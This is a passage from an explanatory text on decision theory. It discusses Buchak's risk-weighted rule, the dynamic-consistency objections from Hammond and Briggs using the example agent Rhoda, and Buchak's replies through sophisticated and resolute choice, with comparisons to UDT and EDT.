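| Risk-weighted value after tails | 30 | 28.8 |

Before the toss, gambling instead of taking the 30 gives Rhoda a 0.1 chance of ending up with nothing and a 0.4 chance of getting 15 more. Tails doubles both chances, to 0.2 and 0.8, so someone who averages has no reason to change her mind. With squared weights, the weight on the possible loss rises from 0.19 to 0.36, while the weight on the possible gain rises only from 0.56 to 0.64.

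Rhoda's preferences violate independence. She prefers 30 to the gamble, but she prefers a coin toss between the gamble and 45 to a coin toss between 30 and 45. Peter Hammond argued in a 1988 proof that anyone who values acts only for their consequences, and meets some plausible conditions on choosing over time, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

If Rhoda foresees her change of mind, she will pay up to 2.7 units for something that forces her to gamble. She will pay the same amount to make her choice before she hears how the coin landed, even though that information is free.

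Briggs extends this objection with a case based on Allais's lotteries, and the same problem can arise for Rhoda. Suppose she can choose before the toss or receive a bonus of 1 unit for waiting until she knows the result. If she waits, she will take the 30 after tails, so waiting is worth 34.75 to her. She therefore chooses in advance, which is worth 36.45 to her. But if she had waited and then gambled, she would have been one unit better off whatever the result.

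#### Buchak's replies

Buchak agrees that some ways of acting on these preferences are irrational. For example, a *naive* chooser adopts the best plan at each moment without considering what she will do later, so she may end up with a plan that is worse in every state than another she could have followed. But Buchak thinks the preferences themselves are rational, because there are two better ways of acting on them.

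A *sophisticated* chooser treats her later choices as facts to predict, as she would another person's. Buchak connects this with the view that rationality concerns what a person does at each time. On this view, Rhoda never had the option of waiting and then gambling, because before the toss she can't make her later self gamble, and after it she can't go back and wait. Her two selves are like two players who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, but who could both have done better. Most game theorists call that outcome unfortunate without calling either player irrational.

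Rhoda can instead be a resolute chooser of McClennen's kind, who waits, collects the bonus and gambles after tails. Buchak connects resolute choice with the view that the person who acts is the one who persists through time, and so chooses between whole plans. She doesn't say which view of agency is correct. She claims only that nobody has reason to combine sophisticated choice with the complaint that Rhoda could have had the better plan. She admits that her theory can't accept both sophisticated choice and requirements on how someone acts over time.

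Buchak also concedes part of a more practical objection from Briggs. In deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, someone who averages can work out the value of each possibility separately and then combine them. Rhoda can do this for "cursed" and "not cursed", because every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one, but not for "topping" and "no topping", because their results overlap in her ranking. Buchak thinks this may even be a good sign, since a sensible buyer would think about the curse first.

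Each of the main replies commits Rhoda to a side in the earlier disputes. If she is resolute, she turns down the 30 after tails, though she would now prefer to take it, because she made a plan that looked good while heads was still possible. A follower of UDT can accept that, but someone who refuses to pay the mugger because the coin has already landed can't easily. If she is sophisticated, she pays to avoid information that would lead her to choose badly by her earlier standard. The follower of EDT did the same when she paid $2,000 not to see the light, and she too could say that she acted correctly at every moment. Anyone who counts that payment against EDT has the same reason to count Rhoda's against the risk-weighted rule.
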